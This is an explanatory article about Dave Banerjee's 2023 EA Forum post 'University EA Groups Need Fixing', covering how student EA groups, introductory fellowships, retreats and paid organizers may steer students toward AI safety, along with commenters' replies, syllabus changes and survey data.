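# "University EA Groups Need Fixing" (2023): Dave Banerjee's critique of student recruitment and the replies

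## The student groups and what the 2023 post said about them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways to do the most good with limited resources. It has more than 200 chapters worldwide, according to The Yale Herald's *The Future Fund Runs Out* (2024), and many of them are student groups at universities. On 3 August 2023 Dave Banerjee, an undergraduate who had just resigned as president of Columbia University's group, published *University EA Groups Need Fixing* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He complained that such groups bring students to AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, through social pressure and with too little thought. He wrote from experience, mostly of one group. In the comments, other organizers, members and staff compared his experience with theirs.

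### How a student group works

A newcomer usually starts with an introductory fellowship, a weekly reading and discussion course with a facilitator, often another student. Columbia calls its version the Arete Fellowship. Groups copy these courses from one another. *The Arete Fellowship*, a forum post from before the fall term of 2019, described the format as two semesters old and already in use at MIT, Duke, Stanford and elsewhere. Its author thought the format suited the top of a group's "funnel". Harvard's version ran for seven weeks in 2023, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* Yale's takes about three hours a week for about eight weeks, according to Dwight Hall's *Yale Effective Altruism*.

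Dames, a student journalist, sat in on one of the Columbia sessions while Banerjee was president, evidently in the spring of 2023. Dames's article, *Long-Term Commitment*, describes an "EA apartment" where two student members lived and the group held its seminars. Banerjee and another leader met with three participants that evening to discuss existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. On a whiteboard were the letters I, T and N, for importance, tractability and neglectedness, the three measures the movement uses to compare problems and decide which deserve work or money first, a process members call cause prioritization. A former president told Dames that three to four hundred Columbia students had taken part in the group's fellowships and programs over three years, and the group was offering at least five fellowships that semester.

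Activities after the course are less structured. Facilitators talk with members one to one. A commenter under Banerjee's post recalled a facilitator who met every member individually, asked what interested them and invited complaints. Keen students apply to more advanced courses, an EA Global conference, or a retreat, where they spend a few days away with other members and invited speakers. Yale's group takes people who have finished the course on a retreat elsewhere in Connecticut. Students who stay involved tend to run the group in a later year, plan a career around one of the movement's causes, or both.

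Students ran the groups, but in 2023 much of their support came from two organizations. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published the handbook that served as the standard introductory syllabus. It also trained and mentored organizers, the students and recent graduates in charge of groups. CEA's *Retrospective* on the fall 2022 round of its accelerator for new groups reports that 63 groups completed the round and 112 organizers received mentorship, 104 of whom also received a stipend.

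The larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its University Organizer Fellowship paid people to direct or support student groups, and Bergal and Zabel, who announced the program, also offered money for group expenses. Open Philanthropy put the total for 2022 to 2024 at about $5.9 million. The foundation funded groups working on topics relevant to improving the long-term future, and named EA as one such topic. The main fund for organizers therefore had a longtermist purpose, based on the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A student who joined a group out of concern for global poverty would have had no particular reason to know about that purpose. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that the fellowship would stop taking applications from EA groups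 after December 2024.

### Banerjee's account

Banerjee first heard of Columbia's group in his freshman year, as a club rumored to be a cult. A friend taking the Arete course told him each week what it had covered. He applied in the spring, finished the course, and loved it. He felt he had found people who cared about improving the world and disliked the careerism around them as much as he did. When he asked the organizers how to get more involved, they pointed him to EA Global in San Francisco and a retreat for longtermist community builders. Both accepted him, and he flew out three months after joining the group.

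He enjoyed the conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations and felt welcome. At the retreat, though, the people around him discussed ideas that were new to him, and he nodded and occasionally said that they made sense. After each conversation he reminded himself not to change his beliefs too much. But nearly everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and by the end he was convinced despite himself. He went home "a self-proclaimed longtermist who prioritized AI safety" and shortly afterwards became president of the group.

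Banerjee began to have doubts several months later. He reread some earlier criticisms of the movement, including a post on community building known as *Bad Omens*, and concluded that he had been duped. He seems to have been bothered most by the social rewards for his poor reasoning. People at EA events rewarded him for saying that he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, without asking for evidence, but once he said he might not be a longtermist, he had to explain himself.

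Banerjee also admits to two mistakes of his own as an organizer. In the last week of an Arete course he was facilitating, he asked the five participants which problem they thought was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in AI, and he now thinks he should have treated their answer as a warning sign and helped them examine it. Instead he spent his time getting them to apply for conferences, workshops and the group's advanced courses. He did not follow up with the other three.

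The second mistake concerns a retreat Banerjee organized for students from Columbia, Cornell, NYU and the University of Pennsylvania who were new to EA. He had felt some pressure to hold one because good community builders were supposed to. He said the social side went well, but he felt he had failed because he had not convinced a single participant to take EA seriously. He knew conversion was not supposed to be the goal, but realized he had been aiming for it anyway.

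From this experience he draws three charges:

- Students in university groups come to prioritize AI safety largely through social pressure and deference (adopting a conclusion because others hold it), while few of them do the cause prioritization that the movement prizes.
- Retreats surround newcomers with confident people and leave no time to check what they hear, so newcomers go home more convinced than the arguments warrant.
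- Organizers receive far too much money for running a college club, and the money buys little extra work.

The post is more hedged than its title. Banerjee accepts that AI safety may be the most important problem of our time. He objects to how students arrive at that view, and would rather have a smaller group that reasons well than a larger one that produces more AI safety researchers. He accepts that everybody has to defer to others on large parts of cause prioritization. He also suspects that he overrates the influence of facilitators, because the students who become deeply involved mostly arrive with a worldview already close to EA's. He warns at the start that disillusionment and a sense of betrayal made his tone more aggressive than he had intended.

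### The reception, and how far the testimony reaches

The post ranked first among the forum's August 2023 posts in an archive copy stored in May 2026, with 379 points and 110 comments. The runner-up had 312 points.

The post's 379 points come from forum users' votes, and an upvote need not mean agreement. The forum has a separate vote for agreeing and disagreeing, and Banerjee himself, in a later comment on someone else's post, suggested that readers who merely reject a conclusion should usually use that vote instead of downvoting. One commenter on his 2023 post admired him mainly for signing his name and tying the post to a resignation, which the commenter thought made it far more valuable than an anonymous complaint. The leader of CEA's university groups team thanked him for writing it and then disputed part of what he had written about retreats. The points show that many readers thought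 the post worth reading, but they don't measure how many student groups fit its description.

Banerjee concedes that his evidence on that question is narrow and that he lacks a complete picture. He knew one group from the inside and learned about others by talking with organizers at selective US universities. Open Philanthropy's list of places where it had supported organizers includes Brown, Carnegie Mellon, Ateneo de Manila and Boğaziçi, so his sample covered only part of the range even among groups with paid organizers.

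Dames interviewed Banerjee before he resigned, which provides a partial check on his account of Columbia. He told the magazine that most of his donations went to animal welfare charities, and that he found it very hard to weigh existential risk against the suffering of farmed animals. That fits his later account of a conviction that faded over some months. It fits less well with his statement that every highly engaged member he knew had converged on AI safety, even allowing for the exceptions he made for people with an earlier commitment to animals or a background in biology. Dames found the group's leaders divided over longtermism. One was a longtermist, Banerjee was at least sympathetic, and a third was ambivalent. This is weaker evidence against convergence than it looks, since a person can put AI safety first without being a longtermist. Dames also spoke to two former participants in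 the Arete course who had doubts about EA. They objected to the doctrine, its indifference to local community and its emphasis on measurement. Neither is quoted as complaining of pressure, and one called the members "very kind people".

Several commenters said Banerjee's account matched their own experience. One, who had helped restart a group at another university, described an "almost identical experience". Nearly every regular member there focused on AI safety, the others would not engage with criticism of it, and those who shared the priority seemed to get more recognition from senior people and easier access to funding. This commenter felt sure that pretending to prioritize AI safety would bring in CEA money, but never tested this. Another reader wrote that the description of retreats matched their own memory almost disconcertingly. A former organizer who had run Yale's in-depth course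 said that nearly everyone who stays long enough to run a university group eventually discovers how much the community has shaped their beliefs.

The reply from CEA's groups lead probably counts for more than any of these, since her team deals with dozens of groups at once. Speaking for herself and not for CEA, she told Banerjee that he was "certainly not alone" and that her team had been tracking the same concerns for a while. She added that roughly the most common reason for turning down a group's request for support was that its organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments for them. This is close to Banerjee's diagnosis, and she had little motive to exaggerate the problem, but it also means that CEA was turning away some of the groups most likely to have it.

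The most direct denial came from an organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, who had seen none of what Banerjee described. The organizer asked which groups he had spoken to before judging all of them, and suggested "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" as a more accurate title. The objection to the title is fair, but the Waterloo group is weak evidence about what happens in groups run like Columbia's, because it had none of the practices Banerjee criticized. It ran no introductory fellowship, held no discussions in which an organizer might push a cause, and paid nobody. Instead, it helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier or a donations advice site, whether or not they identified with EA. Its example does show that a group can work without the practices Banerjee criticized.

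A commenter who had attended Arete seminars at Ivy League universities gave a much briefer but better counterexample. The commenter had seen what looked like fairly sophisticated evaluation of the arguments, and both the course and the type of university matched Banerjee's.

Another commenter facilitated EA's introductory course online, where participants have no local community to impress. In their experience, participants defended their own priorities with little difficulty. Some went on to AI safety, and others to climate change, biological risks or founding charities. But the same commenter shared Banerjee's concern about in-person groups. In 2020, they decided against starting one in Cyprus for fear that it would drift toward a single cause.

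These people all chose to comment, and those with a grievance or a group to defend are the most likely to do so. Their comments show that Banerjee's experience was not unique to him or to Columbia. But nobody in the thread offered a count across groups, so it is unclear from the comments whether a tenth of groups had the problem or most of them.

### Banerjee's later work

Banerjee ended the post by saying that he would spend the next year on his own cause prioritization and on general skills. He then went to work on AI. His forum profile, *Dave Banerjee*, lists a computer science degree from Columbia in December 2024, a job as a security engineer at a hedge fund, several AI safety training programs and fellowships, and a research job at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. His work there includes AI security and the danger that AI will concentrate power in few hands. His *AI Integrity*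 is about protecting AI systems, especially those that governments use, from secret modifications. MATS, an AI safety training program, has a page for his research stream, *Dave Banerjee*, which also lists work on checks and balances for an age of very capable AI.

None of this contradicts the post, which left open that AI safety might deserve the priority students gave it. Banerjee also still seems to think that choosing a cause takes serious work. In a forum poll, he marked 90 percent disagreement with the claim that people can rationally prioritize between causes without engaging deeply with philosophical issues. He cited the theory of how to compare populations of different sizes and the way different moral views of wild animals change the ranking of causes.

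## Whether introductory courses steer students to AI safety

One could take the agreement among the highly engaged members Banerjee knew as a sign that the arguments for AI safety are good, but Banerjee doesn't. His reasoning in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* runs roughly like this:

1. Nearly all the highly engaged members he knows put AI safety first, whether or not they know much about AI.
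2. Few of them have done much cause prioritization of their own.
3. The eight-week introductory course builds toward existential risk, longtermism and AI, and facilitators defend those conclusions when students question them.
4. Students who find those weeks unconvincing tend to leave, so the people who stay and later run the group are mostly people who agreed.
5. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that members reasoned well.

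Banerjee has the least evidence for his claim that few members have done their own thinking. He infers it partly from how hard that thinking is and partly from how little of it he saw at Columbia. He also suspects that many members simply trust 80,000 Hours, the movement's career advice organization, but that few would dare to admit it because choosing causes carefully is so central to EA.

Banerjee caricatures the Arete course week by week to explain how the agreement comes about. Students are first told that they have an immense opportunity to do good, then that some charities are far better than others, then that they should empathize with animals. In week four they are told that the world might end and that they should take this more seriously than anything before it. In week five they are told to care about future people, and that anyone who finds this weird should take ideas more seriously.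 In week six they are told that AI is going to kill everyone and that they should work on it. In week seven they are invited to give their own opinions, but the facilitator answers any criticism with a short lecture defending EA. In week eight they are sent to a conference, a retreat or the San Francisco Bay Area. Banerjee calls this an exaggeration, though he thinks it is close to the truth when a new and excited organizer runs the course.

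One commenter replied that facilitators shouldn't behave like this. CEA and other organizers had written guides for facilitators, and all those the commenter had read told them to help the conversation along without pushing opinions or trying to convince anyone. But Banerjee was describing inexperienced students, who may not follow the guides.

### The syllabus and its later versions

Banerjee has the order of topics right. CEA's handbook covers existential risk, longtermism and AI in its fourth, fifth and sixth chapters. A new organizer commented that three weeks on these topics was too much for an introduction. They had come from vegan advocacy and taken a six-week course with one week on longtermism. After a lot of reading, they came to accept much of longtermism, but they thought three weeks of it at the start might have scared them off. They suggested a six-week course with two optional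 weeks.

Another organizer disagreed, arguing that the three weeks don't teach a single doctrine, since a person can worry about existential risk without being a longtermist, and some of the risks have nothing to do with AI. The organizer also thought leaving the material out would be less honest, because newcomers would soon find the movement's job boards full of AI work and wonder why nobody had mentioned it. Some members of the organizer's own group complained that the course spent too long on charities, but the group had still found the AI week "a bit much" and made its career readings optional.

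When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) released this edition in 2022, it very roughly estimated that half of the content was on general principles, 30 percent on longtermism and existential risk, and 10 percent each on animals and global health. It said AI got more space than bed nets because it takes longer to explain. CEA also wanted the split to reflect the views of people with long experience in EA, who it thought would give more than 60 percent of the movement's future resources to longtermist causes. It worried that readers would "read the room" and conclude that they were meant to believe something the handbook didn't openly say, and it admitted that the split still ran this risk. To reduce the risk, CEA added criticism of each cause and devoted chapter seven to the reader's own doubts.

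CEA says the split roughly matches the average views of the most engaged members. This is somewhat circular, because those members may hold their views partly because of earlier courses, or because people who disagreed left. The syllabus would then pass those views on to the next class. The criticism in the handbook wasn't very strong either. One commenter was "a bit appalled" to find that their own critique of longtermism, which the handbook included, was the best the movement could offer newcomers. Someone replied that good criticism of longtermism from within EA was indeed scarce.

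The three disputed chapters have since become a smaller share of the core reading, but the AI chapter's share has hardly changed. In 2022, CEA estimated that the three chapters took 306 of 748 minutes, or 41 percent. In a copy of *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook* from May 2026, they take 212 of 655 minutes, or 32 percent. Most of the reduction came from the chapter on existential risk, which went from 132 minutes to 49. The AI chapter accounts for about 15 percent of the reading in both versions. The comparison is rough because the two sets of estimates may count different things. The chapters also teach general tools such as expected value and forecasting.

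It's hard to credit Banerjee's post with the later changes to CEA's introductory course. A commenter on the post proposed that courses end by showing students survey data on what members believe, and suggested a thought experiment about how similar priorities would be if EA had started independently in a hundred countries. A member of CEA's online course team liked the survey idea and said the team was already planning an update, but guessed that much of the trouble came from how people treat each other in groups, which new readings wouldn't fix. Four weeks after the post, *Request for public input* (MvK, McCurdy and McGurk, 2023) asked for suggestions and said that CEA planned no fundamental change in the balance of causes. An update in April 2024 reported mostly small edits. Users were fairly happy with the content, and the feedback sometimes conflicted.

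Later additions did more for students drawn to other causes. On 18 February 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Handbook* account posted 13 items on the forum, including guides to jobs in global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety. Banerjee had feared that students who liked the early weeks would think EA had no place for them, and these guides are a sensible response.

CEA's page for *Intro to effective altruism*, an online course starting in November 2026, says facilitators will help participants form their own views. It lists five questions the course will explore, including ones about pandemics and climate change. None mentions AI, though the handbook's AI chapter is one of its longest. This looks a little like the problem the second organizer warned about, that newcomers learn the movement's priorities only after they join.

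### Persuasion, deference and self-selection

We couldn't tell from even an exact record of the readings why members agree. They may have weighed the arguments and been convinced, deferred to people they respect, or leaned toward AI safety from the start and stayed while others left. Banerjee's own explanation mixes all three. He says the late weeks win over students who have passionate facilitators, are "tech bros", or give in to social pressure or emotional appeal.

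Self-selection alone can greatly increase the share of students who favor AI safety, even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical course of 25 students, 10 favor AI safety from the start and 15 don't. If 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second stay involved afterwards, 8 of the 11 remaining members favor AI safety and 3 don't. The share favoring AI safety has risen from 40 percent to 73 percent.

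The effect also compounds. In the example, supporters of AI safety are four times as likely to stay as other members, so each round of departures multiplies the ratio of supporters to others by four. If the same rates applied when members decided whether to become organizers, about 91 percent of organizers would favor AI safety. Someone who mainly knew the organizers would see roughly what Banerjee saw.

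Banerjee suggests this explanation himself when he says he may overestimate facilitators' influence, because keen students mostly arrive with a worldview close to EA's. His exceptions also support it, since the students who came with a commitment to animals or a background in biology kept to related causes. But a worldview close to EA's needn't include any opinion about AI, so his caveat better explains why certain people stay than why they all end up with the same cause. It also fits poorly with his own conversion at a retreat.

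Organizers also do some of the selecting. By following up only with the two participants who chose AI safety, Banerjee could have changed the group's makeup without persuading anyone.

These explanations can also reinforce one another. When dissenters leave a group, it looks unanimous to the next class, and a newcomer may reasonably treat the apparent consensus as evidence. If many members reasoned that way, their agreement would add little to the judgment of the few people they copied. Agreement among members who were persuaded is better evidence, because each has at least looked at the arguments. But their judgments are still far from independent if they all read the same syllabus with a facilitator who defended one side.

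One commenter described the clearest case of deference in the thread, a conversation with a fairly new member of a university group. The student said they "should" believe that longtermism or AI safety was the top cause, but when asked for their actual priority, they said mental health. Another commenter wondered what "priority" meant, since the cause where you can do the most good yourself may differ from the cause that should get the most people, or from the one you care about most. The first commenter thought the student meant a mixture of personal impact and personal concern, and remembered them as hesitant and a little guilty about saying so.

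### Survey evidence

Surveys of the wider movement show a similar lean, though a much weaker one than Banerjee describes. In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey*, 47 percent of highly engaged respondents in 2022 gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, a category that included AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk, while 13 percent gave it only to a near-term cause such as global poverty. Among less engaged respondents, 26 percent favored only a longtermist cause and 31 percent only a near-term one. Being a student made little difference once the analysis controlled for engagement, age and a few other factors.

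Survey evidence also suggests that self-selection is only part of the explanation. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports that 42 percent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. When respondents had to choose one broad cause, 55 percent of those who chose the long-term future had changed cause since joining, compared with 16 percent of those who chose global poverty. The survey doesn't show whether arguments or social pressure led to these changes. It also provides little information about people who left the movement, since they were unlikely to fill it in.

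Elsey and Moss also report a smaller survey from the winter of 2023–24, which asked whether people would have joined if EA had not worked on the causes they cared about at the time. About 57 percent thought they probably would have, but almost a third thought they probably wouldn't have. A course could therefore lose many people by neglecting their cause.

The pattern continued in the 2024 data. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that engagement was by far the strongest predictor of priorities. Highly engaged respondents gave higher ratings to both AI risk and animal welfare, although the introductory course spends only one week on animal welfare. A course that steered people toward AI would not by itself explain the higher ratings for animal welfare.

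All of these surveys compare different people at one moment. Rethink Charity warned that without following the same people over time, it couldn't tell whether a shift between years came from members changing their views, new kinds of members joining, or differences in who answered. Separating these explanations in student groups would require asking students about their priorities before the first session, at the end of the course and a year later, including those who left.

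### Is a background in AI the right test?

Banerjee wrote that if someone with no background in AI finishes the Arete course and decides that AI safety is the most important issue, something has probably gone wrong. He said the same of any cause outside the mainstream, meaning any cause that a person wouldn't already have had good reason to rank highly.

Commenters under *University EA Groups Need Fixing* objected to this on several grounds. One asked whether people need a background in climate science to prioritize climate change, or in development economics to prioritize global poverty. Most students have no training relevant to any major problem, so requiring such training would leave them without a priority. The same commenter argued that exempting mainstream causes doesn't solve this, because trusting those causes means deferring to society, and the way society picks causes isn't obviously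 reliable. Others pointed out that introductory courses on AI safety require little technical knowledge.

Another commenter thought that two of five students prioritizing AI safety was not very strong evidence of groupthink. If anything, the cohort is evidence against the idea that the course reliably produces students with that priority, since three of the five finished it with other priorities.

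One commenter objected that undergraduates new to these questions can't do much original research on them. The commenter thought they should read and judge other people's arguments, as the course asks, and that it would be no surprise if most ended up with the most popular view. Two others replied that judging arguments already counts as cause prioritization, and that Banerjee was worried about students who skip it. The commenter agreed, but added that evaluating and deferring can look similar from outside, and that most people do some of both.

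The commenter who doubted the groupthink charge had a better test, which is whether students can explain the reasons for their beliefs in their own words or fall back on phrases they have heard. This test works for any cause. A student who picks global health because it sounds respectable would fail, and a history student with a good grasp of the case for AI safety would pass. Banerjee doesn't report asking any of his five participants for their reasons, so we can't tell from his account how they would have done.

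Some people well past the introductory course might struggle to argue against longtermism. One commenter had asked a few people with careers in AI-related EA work for the strongest arguments against it, and none had much of an answer. The commenter thought this was partly excusable, since they couldn't have given strong arguments against gravity or evolution either. Others had the opposite experience. One wrote that senior people in the Bay Area had pressed them to explain their concern about AI and to answer counterarguments. The same person thought student groups were laxer, because people in casual conversation ask for reasons when you say something unusual but not when you mention AI risk.

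### Screening and remedies

CEA applied a test of this kind to organizers. Its groups lead, Jessica McCurdy, told Banerjee that it often turned groups down for failing. Interviewers put several counterarguments to applicants. They sometimes accepted students who didn't understand an important argument, because students are there to learn, but they checked that the applicants knew what they didn't understand. The team told rejected applicants to study the common arguments, usually by reading, and encouraged them to apply again. McCurdy conceded that some people got through who shouldn't have. The screening also didn't directly assess course participants, the people Banerjee was most worried about.

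Banerjee proposed writing fellowships for participants, in which students would work through their own cause prioritization on paper. He gave no details, but a forum post two weeks later described an exercise that would suit such a fellowship. The student spends an hour writing the best case for their current choice and another hour attacking it, then lists the points they are least sure of and works out what they would do if they were wrong about them. The handbook already had a short, similar exercise in its seventh week. A whole course of writing would make it much harder for students to agree without thinking the arguments through.

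A New York organizer suggested an easier habit of asking for the strongest counterargument whenever somebody makes a claim. A professor had recently told this organizer that students were increasingly afraid to give the best argument for a view in case others thought they held it. The exercise is less risky for each student if everyone has to do it. Another commenter wanted a syllabus that paired each article with one arguing the opposite, but warned that producing it would take a lot of work.

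Some commenters doubted that students should attempt rigorous cause prioritization. One thought it was close to impossible for most undergraduates, who are still working out what they believe, and that groups would do better to help them think more clearly and make a sensible bet for now. The reply was that students needn't match the rigor of 80,000 Hours to see where their values differ from the organization's or which of its claims they doubt. That seems right, and the goal is modest enough for an eight-week course.

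On 21 August 2023 another forum post took up the same problem for AI safety outreach in general. Its author worried that people who want more AI safety researchers have little incentive to check whether their own arguments are sound. They may, for example, quote the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe without adding that experts disagree widely. The author suggested reading the material together during meetings, starting the discussion by asking someone to summarize the argument, checking whether participants can argue for or against it, and inviting disagreement without letting weak ideas pass. The author also suggested that facilitators stop having conversations meant to persuade.

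The same author gave several reasons why epistemics, meaning how well people form their beliefs, might be overrated. People may do useful work on AI safety without having their own account of why it matters. Too much questioning may leave them confused and inactive, and an organizer's time may be more useful elsewhere. Epistemic standards may already be good enough. AI safety researchers also disagree about so much that it can be hard to tell whether someone reasons badly or just starts from different assumptions.

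The point about useful work is somewhat persuasive, and a commenter on Banerjee's post similarly argued that some people need a push before they will act on an unusual idea, and are glad of it later. But students are choosing careers, and a student who can't say why AI safety matters will have trouble noticing if the reasons stop applying. Bad reasoning is hard to tell from different assumptions, which is a good reason for facilitators not to grade students on their conclusions. This difficulty matters less for the simpler checks, because students can summarize an argument and give the best objection to it whatever they believe.

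## Retreats and paid organizers

Banerjee thinks retreats leave students no time to check arguments. Early in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he says he will discuss why retreats "can be manipulative", but his section on retreats claims that they lead people to take ideas seriously when perhaps they shouldn't. That is a weaker claim, because people can pick up a badly supported belief without anyone manipulating them.

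### When a retreat would be manipulative

Philosophers disagree about exactly how to define manipulation, but most mean influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, or that works by pressure short of force. An estate agent who invents a rival buyer subverts the customer's reasoning, and someone who guilt-trips a friend into lending money uses pressure. Honest persuasion offers people reasons that the speaker thinks are good and leaves them free to reject those reasons. An intense setting doesn't turn honest persuasion into manipulation. A week at a physics summer school can be exhausting and can change a student's mind, but few people would call it manipulative if the lecturers showed their evidence and welcomed objections.

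In Banerjee's account, newcomers at a retreat feel uncomfortable in an unfamiliar place and don't want to stand out by contradicting an organizer. Some also hide their doubts so that the group will accept them. For as long as five days, newcomers hear people talk confidently about subjects they know little about. They are there to meet people, so they can't go off and read the counterarguments, and they end up trusting what they hear. They may look into it properly once they get home, but by then they are far more confident than they would otherwise have been.

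A made-up example shows how much misplaced trust could matter. A student arrives thinking there is a 10 percent chance that AI safety is the most important cause. Ten people tell her that it is, and she treats each opinion as independent evidence, 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds rise from 1:9 to about 6:1, or 86 percent. But if all ten took the view from the same few sources, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion, and she should be at about 14 percent. Later reading that favors neither side won't correct the mistake, because it will leave her estimate at 86 percent.

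Only parts of this could count as manipulation. Most people feel awkward in a strange place whatever the organizers do, but organizers who are friendlier to people when they agree are applying pressure. A full schedule is normal at conferences, but it is manipulative to fill it to keep people from checking what they're told. It is also manipulative for speakers to leave out objections they know to be serious. Trusting well-informed people is often sensible, and the student in the example is reasoning from a wrong assumption about where the others got their views.

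Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Banerjee doesn't accuse anyone of planning this, and the people at retreats who call AI safety the top cause mostly seem to believe it. If manipulation has to be deliberate, they aren't guilty of it. On a looser view, carelessness about whether other people reason well is enough, and an organizer who has heard the complaint and changes nothing is harder to excuse. The student's belief is equally shaky either way, but intent affects the remedy. Well-meaning organizers could fix much of the problem by leaving an afternoon free and assigning a few readings that argue the other side.

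The effect is also not automatic. Banerjee's own retreat for newcomers won nobody over, which fits his account fairly well, because a newcomer surrounded by other newcomers hears confident agreement much less often than Banerjee did at his first retreat.

Banerjee connects all this to a habit the movement encourages, "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing when a new idea should have major consequences. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks this is the wrong strategy for nearly everyone, or at least the last skill to learn, because it is only safe for people who can already tell good arguments from bad ones. Open Philanthropy seems to have had similar priorities for organizers. Bergal and Zabel's 2022 announcement of its fellowship listed taking ideas seriously as a nice extra, below being truth-seeking and understanding the group's subject.

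### Replies about retreats

McCurdy, whose team at CEA had run a summit that Banerjee attended, apologized to him and agreed that the results of retreats vary a lot. But she rejected the idea that they work mainly by disabling people's judgment. She argued that retreats give people time to think about big ideas and how to act on them, which they rarely set aside in ordinary life. Attendees also meet people who already work on these problems, which makes such a career seem possible. Her own first retreats were intense, and she often felt that she didn't belong, but she still found them valuable. She was glad to go home to another community that would argue with her, and she recommends that others keep one too.

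Most of Banerjee's account could be true even if McCurdy is right. They disagree about whether a retreat gives people time to think, which depends on the schedule. Meeting people who have changed careers shows a student that it can be done, but it is little evidence that the cause deserves a career change. McCurdy's advice about other communities is more useful, because outside friends can raise objections that nobody at the retreat raised. The advice is least useful to students whose friends are all in the group, or who have just moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, which Banerjee suspects affects people much as a retreat does.

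A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, supported Banerjee's criticism. The workshops deliberately used the same intense atmosphere as the retreats to make people more open to changing their minds. The commenter thought this was inherently risky, and was impressed that the staff used it only to teach ways of thinking. Many of the staff were extremely worried about existential risk, but the commenter never heard them discuss applying the techniques to AI safety. Banerjee's report that retreats were swaying people toward a cause made the commenter much less keen to continue student recruitment in its existing form.

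This is one person's recollection, but that person used the effect on purpose and thought it worked. It also suggests a workable rule based on whether participants can test what they are taught. They can try a technique at home and drop it if it doesn't help, but they can't easily test the claim that AI safety is the most important problem. Another commenter wanted retreat facilitators to act like philosophy lecturers, who make sure students understand the arguments on both sides and don't much mind which side they take.

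Banerjee also said retreats can be alienating for someone who knows nobody when everyone else seems to be friends already, and he suggested more quick introductions between strangers. He disliked the sense that friendships depended on appearing to have an impact. These complaints are partly about reasoning too, since people who fear losing friends are less likely to admit doubts.

In April 2022, an advocate of retreats published a forum post urging university groups to hold more of them, and Banerjee linked to it unfavorably. On 24 August 2023, three weeks after his post, the advocate withdrew their endorsement and said that his criticism had some merit. They now thought that groups should mainly help people learn and get good at things the world needs, mostly through working and talking together on campus. They based this view partly on what they thought had made the Harvard AI Safety Team,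 a student group, successful. They had also underestimated the cost of retreats, and thought that each one should have a clear purpose and audience, such as introducing people interested in AI policy to people who work on it in Washington. They preferred to call them workshops, and still thought that groups should consider running them.

### Retreats since 2023

CEA continued to run retreats for organizers for a while. CEA (2023) said participants were less willing to recommend its May 2023 summit than similar events. The next event, a three-day retreat in January 2024, did better. In *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?*, the CEA Groups Team (2024) reported that 37 organizers attended and gave it average scores of 8.9 for how likely they were to recommend it and 9.5 on a question about building motivation and connections.

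These scores can't settle the argument with Banerjee, because he was worried about newcomers and these people already ran groups. A retreat that worked as he describes would also leave people highly motivated. The team listed an "accelerated" pledge to give away 10 percent of income among its successes, but someone worried about pressure might object to it.

In December 2024, CEA announced in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes* (2024) that it would skip its usual winter retreat for organizers. CEA considered the retreat relatively valuable, but the team had fewer than three full-time staff and wanted to concentrate on mentoring, hiring and grants. It thought a summer retreat might be more useful because groups could use it to prepare for the academic year. CEA didn't mention reasoning or social pressure in the announcement.

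Student groups could still get money for their own retreats. CEA listed retreat costs among the expenses its group grants covered in January 2025. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice on a University of Washington site, includes retreats among the events the renamed foundation was willing to fund. Students were still organizing them. In *We want to run AI safety events for you!* (2026), four undergraduates mention a weekend EA retreat for 50 people in the northeastern United States that fall.

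### What organizers earned

Banerjee says he received "an outrageous amount of money" for leading Columbia's group but doesn't state the amount. A commenter supplied the pay ranges from Open Philanthropy's page. The foundation offered undergraduates in the United States $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, and proportionally less for part-time work. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less.

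Another commenter noted that American employers commonly count a full-time year as about 2,000 hours, but didn't know whether the foundation did. On that assumption, the range was $22.50 to $40 an hour. By December 2024, Open Philanthropy had lowered it to $21 to $27 an hour for part-time undergraduates. Banerjee suggested $15, though he said the number was offhand. A commenter from Haverford College, a small college in Pennsylvania, recalled that campus jobs there paid $9 to $10 and thought this was too low for anyone. The table shows what a student working 15 hours a week for 30 weeks would earn at each rate.

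| | Per hour | For 450 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's range in 2023 | $22.50–$40 | $10,125–$18,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's range in late 2024 | $21–$27 | $9,450–$12,150 |
| Banerjee's suggestion | $15 | $6,750 |
| Campus jobs at Haverford, as recalled | $9–$10 | $4,050–$4,500 |

CEA's stipends for new groups were smaller. In November 2023 CEA listed $1,500 a semester for five to seven hours of work a week, or roughly $14 to $20 an hour over a 15-week semester.

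The foundation paid this well partly because its surveys suggested that student groups had led a fair number of people into the work it valued most, and that some groups did this much better than others. Zabel also argued that the job was hard, since organizers had to master difficult subjects, mentor their peers and handle conflicts, usually without a manager. She had heard that low pay had put off some promising people. She was fairly confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if this made a very strong group, rather than a median one, 5 percentage points more likely.

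At 450 hours a year, that raise costs $6,750. If one raise in twenty produces an extra very strong group, each such group costs $135,000. That is a lot for a student club, but perhaps not for a funder that expects a strong group to launch several careers it values highly. Zabel couldn't share the foundation's estimates, and called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years.

### What the money did

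Banerjee thought paying organizers did very little. Pay didn't make him take the job more seriously, and he suspected the same was true of others. He wrote that most organizers came from wealthy families, so few needed the money. He also found the pay odd, since other students ran their clubs for free, and he was sure the campus newspaper would attack the group if it found out. His preferred remedy was to pay only students in financial need. Otherwise, he wanted the foundation to survey organizers as they left, cut pay to around $15 an hour if the money had helped somewhat, and stop paying if it hadn't.

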